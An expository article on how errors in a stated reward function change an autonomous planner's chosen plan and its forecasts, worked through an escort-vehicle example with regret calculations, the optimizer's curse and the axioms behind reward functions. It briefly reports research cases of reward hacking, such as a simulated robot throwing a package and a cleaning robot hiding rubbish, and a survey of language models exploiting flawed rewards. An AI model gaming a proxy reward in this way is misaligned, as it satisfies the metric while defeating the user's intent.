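# Interpreting a user's intent as a reward function: how specification error affects autonomous planning

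## What a planner needs from its user

An autonomous planner is a program that decides what a machine, such as a delivery robot or self-driving vehicle, should do next. It uses a model of the world to predict where each available course of action may lead, and a reward function to score the results. The reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and it stands in for what the user wants. Few users think in such numbers, so the user, a designer or another program has to turn what the user wants into a formula, and the formula may not match it. A mismatch is a reward-specification error if it can change either the plan the program chooses or its estimate of how well that plan will go.

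### The escort problem

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) examines how machines might judge their own competence. It describes an unmanned ground vehicle that leads a small convoy through a road network to protect a VIP while a hostile pursuer moves through the same roads. Ground sensors cover parts of the network and sometimes give false alarms, so the vehicle can only estimate where the pursuer is. At each step it can go straight on, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is. It should leave the network as quickly as possible without meeting the pursuer. A human supervisor watches the vehicle and can make it more aggressive or more cautious, but does not know in detail how it works.

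The two aims conflict. Some paths let the vehicle locate the pursuer before heading for the exit but take much longer, while others reach the exit quickly but leave the vehicle with little idea where the pursuer is. As a simple example, suppose the network has only two ways out, a short road on which the pursuer often appears and a long one that it seldom reaches. Suppose also that the sensors show the pursuer's position at every step. The short road is still risky because the pursuer's next move is uncertain.

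The description does not give enough information to decide which road the vehicle should take. The choice depends on how likely capture is on each road and how much delay the supervisor would accept to avoid it.

### From a task to a decision

A planner needs the task in a standard form, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). This model came out of operations research in the 1950s.

| Part of an MDP | What it is | In the escort problem |
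|---|---|---|
| States | The situations that can arise | The positions of the vehicle and the pursuer |
| Actions | The choices open to the planner | Straight on, left, right, back, stay |
| Transition model | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | Where a steering command takes the vehicle, and where the pursuer may go |
| Reward function | A number for each state and action | A small charge per step, a large penalty for capture, a large bonus for reaching the exit |
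| Discount factor (γ) | A number, usually between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards | How much less an exit counts if it comes late |

The transition model describes both how the pursuer behaves and how reliably the vehicle moves. In several simulations by Israelsen and colleagues, the vehicle moved in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise ended up at a different neighbouring point. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If the order of earlier events matters to the user, the state has to include that order.

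A policy, π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state. From a given start, a policy can lead to many different courses of events, because the world is uncertain. Each course of events earns a return, which is the sum of its rewards after discounting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives after two steps adds 810 to the return. The expected return of a policy is the average over all the courses of events, h, that it might produce, with each one weighted by its probability:

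V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · G(h)

The planner chooses the policy with the largest V. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, treats this as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle, the rule that a rational agent picks the option with the best average result. In principle the planner could compute V for every policy, but real problems have far too many policies to list. Planners therefore use shortcuts. Some sample possible futures and search only the states that the machine could reach from its current state.

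### The two parts of a forecast

In reaching a decision, the planner also forecasts an outcome distribution for any policy, which consists of the possible courses of events, their probabilities and their returns. The probabilities and the returns come from different sources.

The probability of a course of events is a product of the policy's choices and the world's responses:

P(h | π) = π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

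Here s stands for states, a for actions and T for the transition model. The reward does not appear in the product. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) write the same product in a more general form in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They deliberately separate goals from the environment. A goal ranks histories, and the environment limits which of them can happen.

Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, turned this separation into a working method. Their program learns, without using any reward, how a policy's time may be divided among states. In one example, a policy reaches the fork of a T-shaped maze and then goes back, right or left with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, which gives three patterns of visits. Assigning a reward to every state gives each pattern a return, and so gives the full distribution of returns. If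 the rewards change, the new distribution can be computed with no further learning. The result requires a deterministic reward, meaning that the same state always gives the same reward.

If only the expected return matters, less information is enough. A policy's occupancy frequency for a state is how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum, over all states, of each state's occupancy frequency times its reward.

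If the escort vehicle's policy stays fixed, changing the reward changes the scores but not how often the pursuer catches the vehicle. A planner, though, chooses its policy by score, so a new reward can lead it to send the vehicle down the other road, which changes the chance of capture.

### What intent covers

Israelsen and colleagues (2018) borrow the term "intent frame" for the set of goals, plans, constraints, stipulations and value statements that a user has in mind when delegating a task. The escort supervisor's goal is to get the convoy to the exit, and a constraint might be that the convoy must not use a certain road.

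Intent also includes trade-offs, which are harder to state. The 2018 paper suggests a reward of −1 for each step on the road, −1,000 for capture and +1,000 for reaching the exit. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version, with a doughnut truck in place of the convoy and a motorcycle gang in place of the pursuer. It keeps the two large numbers but gives a reward of −100 for each step. The penalty for capture therefore equals a thousand steps of delay on the first scale and ten on the second. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, not measurements of a real user, but a supervisor who asks for a quick exit without capture has given no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

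Users may also not think to mention things that matter. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold but did not exclude his food and family. For a delivery truck, Israelsen and colleagues list fuel use, potholes and speed limits as factors that would change the task considerably if the designers had not allowed for them. Some omissions are reasonable. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) point out in *Expectation Alignment* that people may not bother to rule out what they believe is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

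A user puts part of their intent into an instruction. Someone writes a reward function to match the instruction, a planner or learning program computes a policy from the reward, and the policy produces an outcome. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) followed this whole chain with a simulated humanoid robot. The instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and push it gently to a target. Under a reward written by Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the reward as computer code, the robot got the package to the target by throwing it instead of pushing it gently.

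The benchmark's success test checks only whether the robot reached the goal, so it did not distinguish a throw from a push. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second measure, in which a vision-language model rated videos of the robot on how well it had followed the instruction. On four whole-body tasks, their system, which revises the reward after a similar review of the robot's behaviour, had about the same success rate as Eureka and a higher rating for following instructions. The rating compares behaviour only with what the user wrote, so it does not cover anything the user left out.

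The stated reward, r̂, is the function that the planner receives and optimises. The intended reward, r*, is the function that would score outcomes exactly as the user would, if such a function exists. Many papers call r̂ the proxy reward and r* the true reward.

### Wrong reward, wrong model, weak solver

Suppose the vehicle takes the short road and the pursuer catches it. The reward may be at fault: the planner predicted the risk correctly but chose the road anyway because the reward penalised capture too little compared with delay. Or the transition model may have underestimated how often the pursuer used that road. The reward and model may both have favoured the long road, but the solver, the algorithm that computes the policy, stopped before finding it. The capture may also have been bad luck, since a sound plan sometimes fails under uncertainty.

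Misalignment with the user's intent, an invalid model and a poor solver lead to outcomes that look the same but need quite different remedies, so Israelsen and colleagues assess the three separately. In one of their simulations, on a road network with several escape routes, a policy that the solver had not finished computing earned a negative total reward in every run. Someone who saw only those totals might have attributed them to the road network instead of the unfinished policy.

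The three faults also differ in how people can check for them. They can check a transition model by using logs of past trips to see whether the pursuer and the vehicle moved in each direction as often as the model predicted. They can check a solver by comparing it with a better solver on the same problem. To check the reward, they have to compare it with the user's own view of which outcomes are better, which isn't recorded in logs of the vehicle's movements.

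In practice, engineers do not always design the reward independently of the solver. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the usual routine, in which engineers characterise the desired behaviour, write a reward whose best policy would show it, train the system, look at what it does, and start again. Current deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, is not guaranteed to find the best policy, so a correct reward can still lead to the wrong behaviour. Engineers then look for a reward that makes their particular algorithm behave acceptably. The resulting reward may suit the algorithm better than it describes the task.

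### What a stated reward is

One view is that the stated reward defines the task, and the planner's job is to maximise it. This view draws on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward and discount matching a person's preferences over histories exist if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, one of which forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The discount may have to vary from step to step.

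*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward of the standard kind, which is based on the current state and action. One of its examples has two states with two actions in each, and a user who accepts any policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Every reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the forbidden one just as good. This problem disappears if the user allows the three acceptable policies to differ in value. Even when a perfect reward exists, it may not have been written down.

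On another view, the stated reward is evidence about what the user wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who writes a reward for a robot she expects to cross only grass and dirt, but the robot then encounters lava. In a world without lava, a reward that ignores it and a reward that penalises it lead to the same behaviour. The robot therefore learns very little from her choice of the first about whether she wants it to avoid lava, and it should plan with that uncertainty in mind.

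In Mechergui and Sreedharan's account, a user starts with expectations about how the machine should behave, such as which places it should reach or avoid. The user then looks for a reward that would produce this behaviour, given what they believe about the machine and its surroundings. If those beliefs are mistaken, the reward can produce the expected behaviour in the world the user imagines but not in the real one, and there may be no single true reward for the planner to recover.

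Each view bears on three practical disputes. The first is whether a small reward error does only a little harm. Nearly correct numbers might give a nearly correct plan, but a slight change in the scores can also reverse which plan the planner chooses. The second is whether stronger planning helps. A better solver finds plans that score higher on the stated reward, which helps as long as high scores match what the user wants but may hurt otherwise. The third is whether anyone can find the error before the system acts. The planner's forecast comes from the same reward as its plan, so a check has to use something else, perhaps further questions to the user or trials in a simulator, and people disagree about how much such checks can catch.

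## How a reward error changes the plan and the forecast

We can calculate the effect of a wrong reward in the escort problem by assigning illustrative numbers to the two roads. Suppose the short road takes 20 steps and carries a 10% chance of capture, while the long road takes 60 steps and carries a 2% chance. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the exit adds 100. For simplicity, the step penalties for the whole route apply even if the pursuer catches the vehicle partway, and there is no discounting.

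That leaves the penalty for capture, c. The expected returns of the two routes are:

Fast: 0.90 × 100 − 20 − 0.10c = 70 − 0.1c

Slow: 0.98 × 100 − 60 − 0.02c = 38 − 0.02c

The supervisor regards a capture as costing 1,000, but whoever wrote the stated reward put in 100.

| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture | 10% | 2% |
| Return if the vehicle exits | 80 | 40 |
| Return if captured, stated penalty | −120 | −160 |
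| Return if captured, intended penalty | −1,020 | −1,060 |
| Expected stated return | 60 | 36 |
| Expected intended return | −30 | 18 |
| Valuation error | 90 | 18 |

The planner takes the fast route because its expected stated return is 60, compared with 36 for the slow route. The supervisor would have taken the slow route, because its expected intended return is 18, compared with −30 for the fast route. The valuation error is a policy's expected stated return minus its expected intended return, which for the fast route is 60 − (−30) = 90. The regret is the expected intended return the supervisor loses because the vehicle did not take the better route, which is 18 − (−30) = 48.

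### Three effects of one wrong number

The wrong penalty changes which events are likely because it changes the plan. The planner correctly forecasts a 10% chance of capture on the fast route whatever the penalty, but the wrong penalty makes it choose that route over one with a 2% risk. Over 1,000 trips, the supervisor should expect about 100 captures instead of 20, which matches the planner's forecast for the fast route.

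The wrong penalty also changes the value that the planner places on each event. It scores a capture 900 points too high on either road. Capture happens in 10% of trips on the fast route, which gives a valuation error of 0.10 × 900 = 90, and in 2% of trips on the slow one, which gives 0.02 × 900 = 18. The same sum works for any policy. Take the gap between the stated and the intended reward for each state and action, multiply it by the policy's occupancy frequency there, d, and add up the results:

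E(π) = Σ d(s, a) · [r̂(s, a) − r*(s, a)]

So the same reward function can give a good forecast for one policy and a bad one for another, depending on how often each policy reaches states where the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses a similar measure but averages the absolute gap, so a reward that is too high in one state cannot offset one that is too low in another. These errors do offset each other in a forecast of average return, so the signed sum is the relevant measure here.

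Third, a reward error affects the standard by which the user judges the forecast. An expected return of 60 means little to most people, so some systems ask the user for a minimum acceptable return and report how the predicted returns compare with it. In the escort problem, Israelsen and colleagues link this minimum to the longest time the user would accept to reach the exit. Here, a supervisor who wants the vehicle out within 50 steps would set the minimum at 50, because an exit after 50 steps returns 100 − 50. The fast route meets this standard in 90% of trips and the slow route never does. But a minimum of 50 means "within 50 steps" only if an exit adds 100 and each step subtracts 1.

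*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) used a minimum acceptable reward of 0 in an experiment with people and simulated robots. For each task, the robot ran 100 simulations, compared the resulting rewards with 0, and turned the comparison into a message such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". This comparison reflects the robot's chance of reaching the goal only if successful trips score above 0 and failed ones score below it.

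The two published versions of the escort reward show that a route's chance of clearing the minimum can differ greatly from its chance of escape. Both give 1,000 for an exit, but the first subtracts 1 per step and the second subtracts 100. On the first scale, an escape in 20 steps returns 980, so the fast route clears 0 in 90% of trips. On the second, the same escape returns −1,000 and the route never clears 0, although the vehicle still escapes in 90% of trips. If the supervisor's own trade-off matches the first scale and the planner has the second, the planner will report that the route will almost certainly fall short of the minimum, and the supervisor cannot tell from that report whether the convoy will escape.

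Such a report can look sound even when the capture penalty is wrong. The fast route scores above the minimum of 0 in 90% of trips whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000, so that percentage doesn't show how bad the other 10% are. A measure that also counted how far those trips fall below the minimum would change with the penalty, but it would use the stated penalty of 100 and give a shortfall of 120 instead of 1,020.

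### The switching point

Without the capture penalty, the fast route scores an average of 32 points more per trip than the slow one. It saves 40 steps, worth 40 points, but makes eight fewer exits per hundred trips, which loses an average of 8 points per trip. It also leads to eight more captures per hundred trips, so a penalty of c points per capture lowers its average score by 0.08c relative to the slow route. The routes are equally good when 0.08c = 32, or c = 400. The planner takes the fast route below that penalty and the slow one above it.

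The next table keeps the intended penalty at 1,000 and varies the stated one.

| Stated penalty | Route chosen | Forecast return | Intended return | Valuation error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fast | 60 | −30 | 90 | 48 |
| 399 | Fast | 30.1 | −30 | 60.1 | 48 |
| 401 | Slow | 29.98 | 18 | 11.98 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Slow | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Slow | −2 | 18 | −20 | 0 |

Raising the stated penalty from 100 to 399 would make the forecast much more accurate but would not improve the plan. Raising it to 401 would remove the entire regret of 48. From 401 to 1,000, the plan is right and only the forecast improves. At 2,000, the planner still picks the right road but undervalues it, and a supervisor who saw a forecast of −2 might cancel a worthwhile trip.

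When the vehicle changes roads at the switching point, the planner's forecast moves only from 30.1 to 29.98, because the two routes are almost equally good under the stated reward. The same switch changes the value to the supervisor by 48, but someone who watched only the forecast would have no reason to think anything important had happened.

The harm at a stated penalty of 399 comes from a large reward error, since 399 is 601 below the intended penalty. If the supervisor had intended a penalty of 410 instead, the vehicle would still take the wrong road, but the regret would be only 0.8. For any stated penalty below 400, the regret is 0.08 times the intended penalty, minus 32, so it grows gradually as the intended penalty rises above 400. General regret bounds extend this reasoning to problems with many policies. The regret changes in a single large jump partly because there are only two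 roads. With more roads of intermediate length and risk, the vehicle could move to safer ones in stages as the stated penalty rose, and the regret would fall in smaller steps.

### Wrong weights, missing features and wrong measurements

Both penalties rank a fast exit first, then a slow exit, capture on the fast road, and capture on the slow road, so a reviewer who checked the stated reward one outcome at a time would find nothing wrong with it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models exploit flawed rewards, defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the intended order of preference. The escort reward preserves that order when the outcomes are certain. It fails when the planner has to compare gambles, such as a 10% and a 2% chance of capture, as a planner in an uncertain world always does.

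Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied both kinds of check to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Of the ten papers they examined closely, nine gave enough information for the calculation. In the first check, seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. The second check calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked scored higher than driving it. Even under the strictest reward function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 before that happened. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for any of the nine reward functions to require safer driving than theirs.

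The escort reward has a similar limit. If the vehicle can stay at home for a return of 0, a trip on the fast route at the stated penalty is worth making only if the chance of capture is below 40%. At the intended penalty the limit is about 7%, so the supervisor would rather cancel the trip than send the convoy down a road with a 10% risk of capture.

Knox and colleagues argue that the final reward can include the full collision penalty, even for a car that learns by trial and error. Such a car drives badly at first, so one defence of low penalties is that a heavy one might teach it never to move. Designers can avoid this by starting from a better policy, or by beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

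In these cases the reward function contains the right feature with the wrong weight. A reward function can also leave a feature out. If a driving reward pays for progress and ignores the passengers' experience, as Knox and colleagues point out, the car may learn to accelerate hard and drive jerkily. In the formula for valuation error, a missing feature is one with a weight of zero. In practice, it is harder to spot than a wrong weight because there is no number for a reviewer to question.

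A reward function can also have the right goal but measure it badly. Singha gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for visible cleanliness and so might hide rubbish instead of disposing of it. Giving cleanliness more weight would not correct this, because it would also increase the reward for hiding rubbish. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) treats these errors separately from wrong weights and adds a third group, in which the measurement is sound but covers too small an area. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

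### What the regret is made of

Valuation error and regret are different quantities, as the table of penalties shows, but an exact identity connects them. Write V̂(π) for a policy's expected stated return and V*(π) for its expected intended return, so that its valuation error is E(π) = V̂(π) − V*(π). Let π̂ be the policy that the planner chose and π* the best one under the intended reward. The regret is then:

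Regret = V*(π*) − V*(π̂)

Since V*(π) = V̂(π) − E(π) for every policy, this becomes:

Regret = [V̂(π*) − E(π*)] − [V̂(π̂) − E(π̂)]

Rearranging the terms gives:

Regret = E(π̂) − E(π*) − [V̂(π̂) − V̂(π*)]

Regret is the chosen policy's valuation error, minus the best policy's valuation error, minus the chosen policy's advantage under the stated reward. In the escort problem, these terms are 90, 18 and 24 (60 − 36), so regret is 90 − 18 − 24 = 48.

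The subtraction cancels any error common to all policies, so such an error does not affect the plan. If the stated reward added 50 points at the start of every trip, both forecasts would be 50 points too high and the vehicle would take the same road. The vehicle chooses a worse policy only if the stated reward overvalues it, relative to the better policy, by enough to overcome the better policy's lead.

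A planner can also forecast its return perfectly and still choose the wrong plan. Suppose both rewards set the capture penalty at 500, which makes the fast route worth 20 and the slow route worth 28. The stated reward also subtracts 10 for a toll on the slow route, but the supervisor does not care about the toll. The planner therefore values the slow route at 18 and takes the fast one. Its forecast of 20 is correct, but its regret is 8, as the identity gives: 0 − (−10) − (20 − 18) = 8. The error is entirely in the value of the slow route, so no number of trips on the fast route would reveal it.

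The last term is positive or zero if the solver has found the best policy under the stated reward. If the solver stopped early, the chosen policy may score lower on the stated reward than π* does, in which case the term is negative and subtracting it adds to the regret. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derive a split of the same form for programs that learn a policy from a fixed set of past data, where the errors come from having too little data about some actions rather than from the reward function.

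### Why optimisation favours overvalued policies

The identity also yields a fact about which policies a planner tends to choose. Moving the last term to the other side gives:

E(π̂) − E(π*) = Regret + [V̂(π̂) − V̂(π*)]

Regret is never negative, and the bracket isn't either if the solver has found an optimal policy for the stated reward. The stated reward therefore overvalues the chosen policy at least as much as it overvalues the best one. A policy's stated score is its intended value plus its valuation error, so either part can raise it to the top of the ranking. The forecast can still be too low. With a stated penalty of 2,000, the planner undervalues the fast road by 100 and the slow road, which it takes, by only 20.

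Decision analysts call the same tendency the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each is estimated with a random error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 0.85 with three options and about 1.77 with 16. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to be worth less than estimated, and the expected shortfall grows with the number of options. The effect weakens when the options differ clearly in value, because errors then seldom change which one ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some faulty simulation figures but found that this pattern still held.

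Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, a program scores them on a small set of test questions, and the best one replaces the current version if it scores higher. With 16 questions in that set, the final version's score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

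More data helped there because much of the error was random. An error in a reward function is usually fixed. For example, the stated penalty for capture stays at 100 however many trips the planner simulates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows the effect of optimising with a fixed error. In one example, a program chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak just below 1 and then drops to 0, but the program models it as a single straight line through the origin.

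If the peak is at 0.99 and its height is 100, the fitted line is very close to the truth almost everywhere, with a root-mean-square error of less than 6 points. But the line keeps rising past the peak, so the program chooses level 1, predicts a benefit of 99.5 and gets nothing. If the line stands for the stated reward, the identity gives a loss of 99.5 − (−1.5) − 1 = 100, which is the entire benefit available. The predicted benefit of the wrong choice was only 1 point higher than that of the right one. Checking the choice against a second model fitted to separate data would not help, because the example already assumes unlimited data and the second model would be the same line.

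Bastani and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which a program assigns refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. They built artificial data that resembled a published study, but arranged it so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method of evaluation still estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of the problem. An evaluation can therefore show a gain of that size when there is none, if it relies on the kind of model that the optimiser has already exploited. The published gains may still be real, and one of the research groups has since established its gains with a method that does not depend on predicted outcomes.

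Of 53 surveyed papers that evaluated a decision policy with a model, 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to judge it. A planner that forecasts its return with its stated reward does the same. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids the bias this creates by judging a policy on real test outcomes that the optimiser did not use. This works when the outcome model is wrong, because the real outcomes differ from its predictions. Real outcomes are not enough to reveal a wrong reward, because someone still has to score them. If the escort vehicle made 1,000 trips on the fast road and the planner scored them with its stated reward, the average would be near 60, as it had forecast. The error of 90 would appear only if the supervisor scored the captures.

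## First view: plan as if the reward were exact

A standard MDP planner treats the stated reward as a complete and correct account of the task and looks for the policy that scores highest. The people who build such planners need not believe that the reward is exact. In the 2025 version of *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen and colleagues call a planner's value function "only an inexact best guess approximation" of what its user or designer wants, but they still assume an exact reward when they calculate how confident the planner should be. There are good reasons for this assumption.

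### What a fixed reward makes possible

No policy is best until someone has specified the reward. If the capture penalty could be either 100 or 1,000, the escort vehicle's planner could not choose between the two roads, because the better road changes at a penalty of 400. It would need another rule for handling the uncertainty, such as averaging over the possible penalties or planning for the worst one, and someone would have to choose that rule too.

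A fixed reward also lets engineers test one part of a system at a time. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a study of the axioms behind reward functions, lists as an advantage of utility theory that people can specify what they want separately from how the environment works, especially if the environment is complex or unknown. The same separation helps engineers test solvers. Israelsen and colleagues rate a solver by simulating its policies and those of a slower "trusted" solver on the same problem, then measuring how far apart the two distributions of total reward are, and in which direction. On a road network with 13 junctions, solvers that searched 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which searched 9. On a network with 45 junctions, the trusted solver searched 25 moves ahead, and of the other depths they tried, only 22 and 28 matched it. An engineer doesn't have to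 decide how bad a capture is to learn from this that larger networks need a deeper search.

The last advantage is that responsibility is easier to trace. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) describe autonomy as delegation in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of how machines can earn an appropriate level of trust. The user, as supervisor, sets the goals and constraints, and the machine works out how to do the task. If the pursuer catches the convoy because the penalty was too low, an investigator can find the number in the reward function and ask who set it. That would be harder if the planner had revised the penalty based on its own guess about the supervisor's intent.

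This argument is weaker when the responsible person does not understand the number. The escort supervisor may never have seen the penalty, let alone learned that the vehicle changes roads at 400.

### The reward hypothesis

Planning as if the reward were exact makes sense only if an exact reward could exist. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that one can exist for any goal, though *Reinforcement Learning* notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences between gambles over histories, and give five axioms those preferences must satisfy for an exact reward to exist. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, published in the 1940s.

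| Axiom | What it requires | In the escort problem |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The user can compare any two gambles, if only to call them equally good | The supervisor can weigh a fast trip with a 10% risk against a slow one with a 2% risk |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle | She does not prefer the short road to the long one, the long one to staying at home, and staying at home to the short one |
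| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which is better | If a coin toss may cancel the trip, the better road is still the better road |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Some risk of capture exactly cancels the benefit of a faster exit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step | A wait at a junction shrinks the gap between any two later outcomes in the same proportion |

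In the escort problem, continuity guarantees that a finite capture penalty exists. Suppose the supervisor must choose between a guaranteed exit on the slow road, worth 40, and a gamble on the fast road, where an exit is worth 80 and a capture adds an extra penalty of c. She is indifferent when the chance of capture on the fast road is 40/(100 + c), which is about 3.6% at the intended penalty of 1,000 and 20% at the stated penalty of 100. If she would not accept any added risk, however much time it saved, no finite penalty can represent her preferences. She then ranks plans by risk first and uses time only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* develops a separate framework for this kind of ordering, which is called lexicographic.

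The first four axioms are enough to give every history a utility, u. They also give a reward of sorts, since each step can earn the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, and a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. When all five hold, there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the current step t, such that for any later history h:

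u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient procedure for building r and γ from the preferences, and they have written the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The reward is unique except for its scale, so doubling every number in the escort reward would leave the supervisor's preferences unchanged. The two published versions differ in more than scale and therefore describe supervisors with different preferences.

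Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, found that a plain sum of rewards suffices only if preferences meet a further condition, additivity. Otherwise each step also needs a multiplier, which serves as the discount. They add that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow one fixed policy, because the reward can be +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Writing that reward requires already having the policy, so a planner is unnecessary.

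Real instructions can break the axioms. Suppose the supervisor wants the fastest plan with at most a 5% chance of capture. The fast road carries a 10% risk and the slow road 2%, so she chooses the slow road. Now suppose a coin toss cancels half of all trips. The risks fall to 5% and 1%, both within the limit, so she switches to the fast road. This switch violates independence, and no single capture penalty can reproduce both choices. Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example to show that such limits can also violate continuity.

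A second objection is that some goals may not share a scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the hypothesis requires ruling out options that are neither better than, worse than nor equal to one another, and values with no common measure. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a claim by David Silver and colleagues that a single number can represent many kinds of goal, including risk aversion and weighted combinations of objectives. A weighted combination suits a supervisor who trades delay against risk at a fixed rate, but not one who has a 5% limit.

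When a goal violates only the fifth axiom, as some risk-averse goals do, defenders of this view may be able to fix the problem by adding a record of earlier events to the state. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance events in the environment and still derives a reward and a discount. Human inconsistency is harder to address. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge extensive evidence that people's choices violate the axioms. They reply that stating a goal is different from acting on it, and their theorem presumes that people can state their goals rationally.

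The theorem therefore supports this view for users whose preferences meet the conditions, because it shows that an intended reward exists and that only its scale is arbitrary. But it gives no reason to think that the stated reward matches the intended one. For example, an escort reward with a capture penalty of 100 satisfies all five axioms, and so does one with a penalty of 1,000.

### Five factors of self-confidence

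Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the most developed attempt to have planners assess their own competence, assumes that the reward is exact. In earlier work on "machine self-confidence", experts entered by hand how confident a system should be in each situation. In 2016, Matthew Aitken, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues proposed that the planner could calculate this from information it already had, and divided the calculation into five factors. Israelsen and colleagues kept the five factors in their 2018 paper and renamed some of them in the later one.

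| Question | 2018 name | 2025 name | Calculated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system correctly turn the user's intentions into a task? | Interpretation of user intent and task (x_I) | Alignment with user intent (I_A) | No |
| Are its model and data a good enough stand-in for the world? | Model and data validity (x_M) | Model and data validity (I_M) | Only in limited versions |
| Is its solver good enough for this problem? | Solver quality (x_Q) | Solver quality (I_S) | Yes |
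| Are the outcomes it predicts acceptable? | Expected outcome assessment (x_O) | Expected outcome assessment (I_O) | Yes |
| What does past experience suggest? | Past history and experiences (x_P) | Historical performance and experience (I_H) | No |

The factor for intent changed in meaning as well as name. The 2018 paper describes it mainly as a check on translation, such as how well a language interface turns a user's words into a reward function. In the 2025 version, a perfect score would mean that the whole MDP, including its states and transition model, exactly specifies what the supervisor wants. This is a much stronger condition, which a correct capture penalty alone would not meet.

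According to the paper, some factors have seen more progress than others because they are easier to measure. Solvers and simulated trips produce policies, returns and other quantities that a program can compare with a standard. The choice of states and rewards comes earlier and is harder to measure because it depends on the user's intent and the designer's judgement. The paper's limited version of model validity uses a "surprise index", which indicates how unlikely the observed events were under the model. If the pursuer keeps appearing in the places the model rated least likely, confidence in the model falls.

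### How outcome assessment works

Outcome assessment starts with a finished policy and a minimum acceptable return, z*, which a person supplies. The calculation has four steps:

1. Simulate the policy many times in the planner's own model of the world. Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for one road network.
2. Add up the rewards in each run, without discounting, to obtain a distribution of returns.
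3. Find the average amount by which returns exceed z*, counting runs that fall short as zero. This is the upper partial moment (UPM). Find the average shortfall in the same way, which gives the lower partial moment (LPM), and divide the first by the second.
4. Convert the ratio to a score between −1 and 1.

If f is the estimated distribution of returns, z, the third step is:

UPM/LPM = ∫ (z − z*) f(z) dz, taken above z*, ÷ ∫ (z* − z) f(z) dz, taken below z*

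The fourth step is:

I_O = 2 / (1 + e^(−k · log(UPM/LPM))) − 1 = (UPM^k − LPM^k) / (UPM^k + LPM^k)

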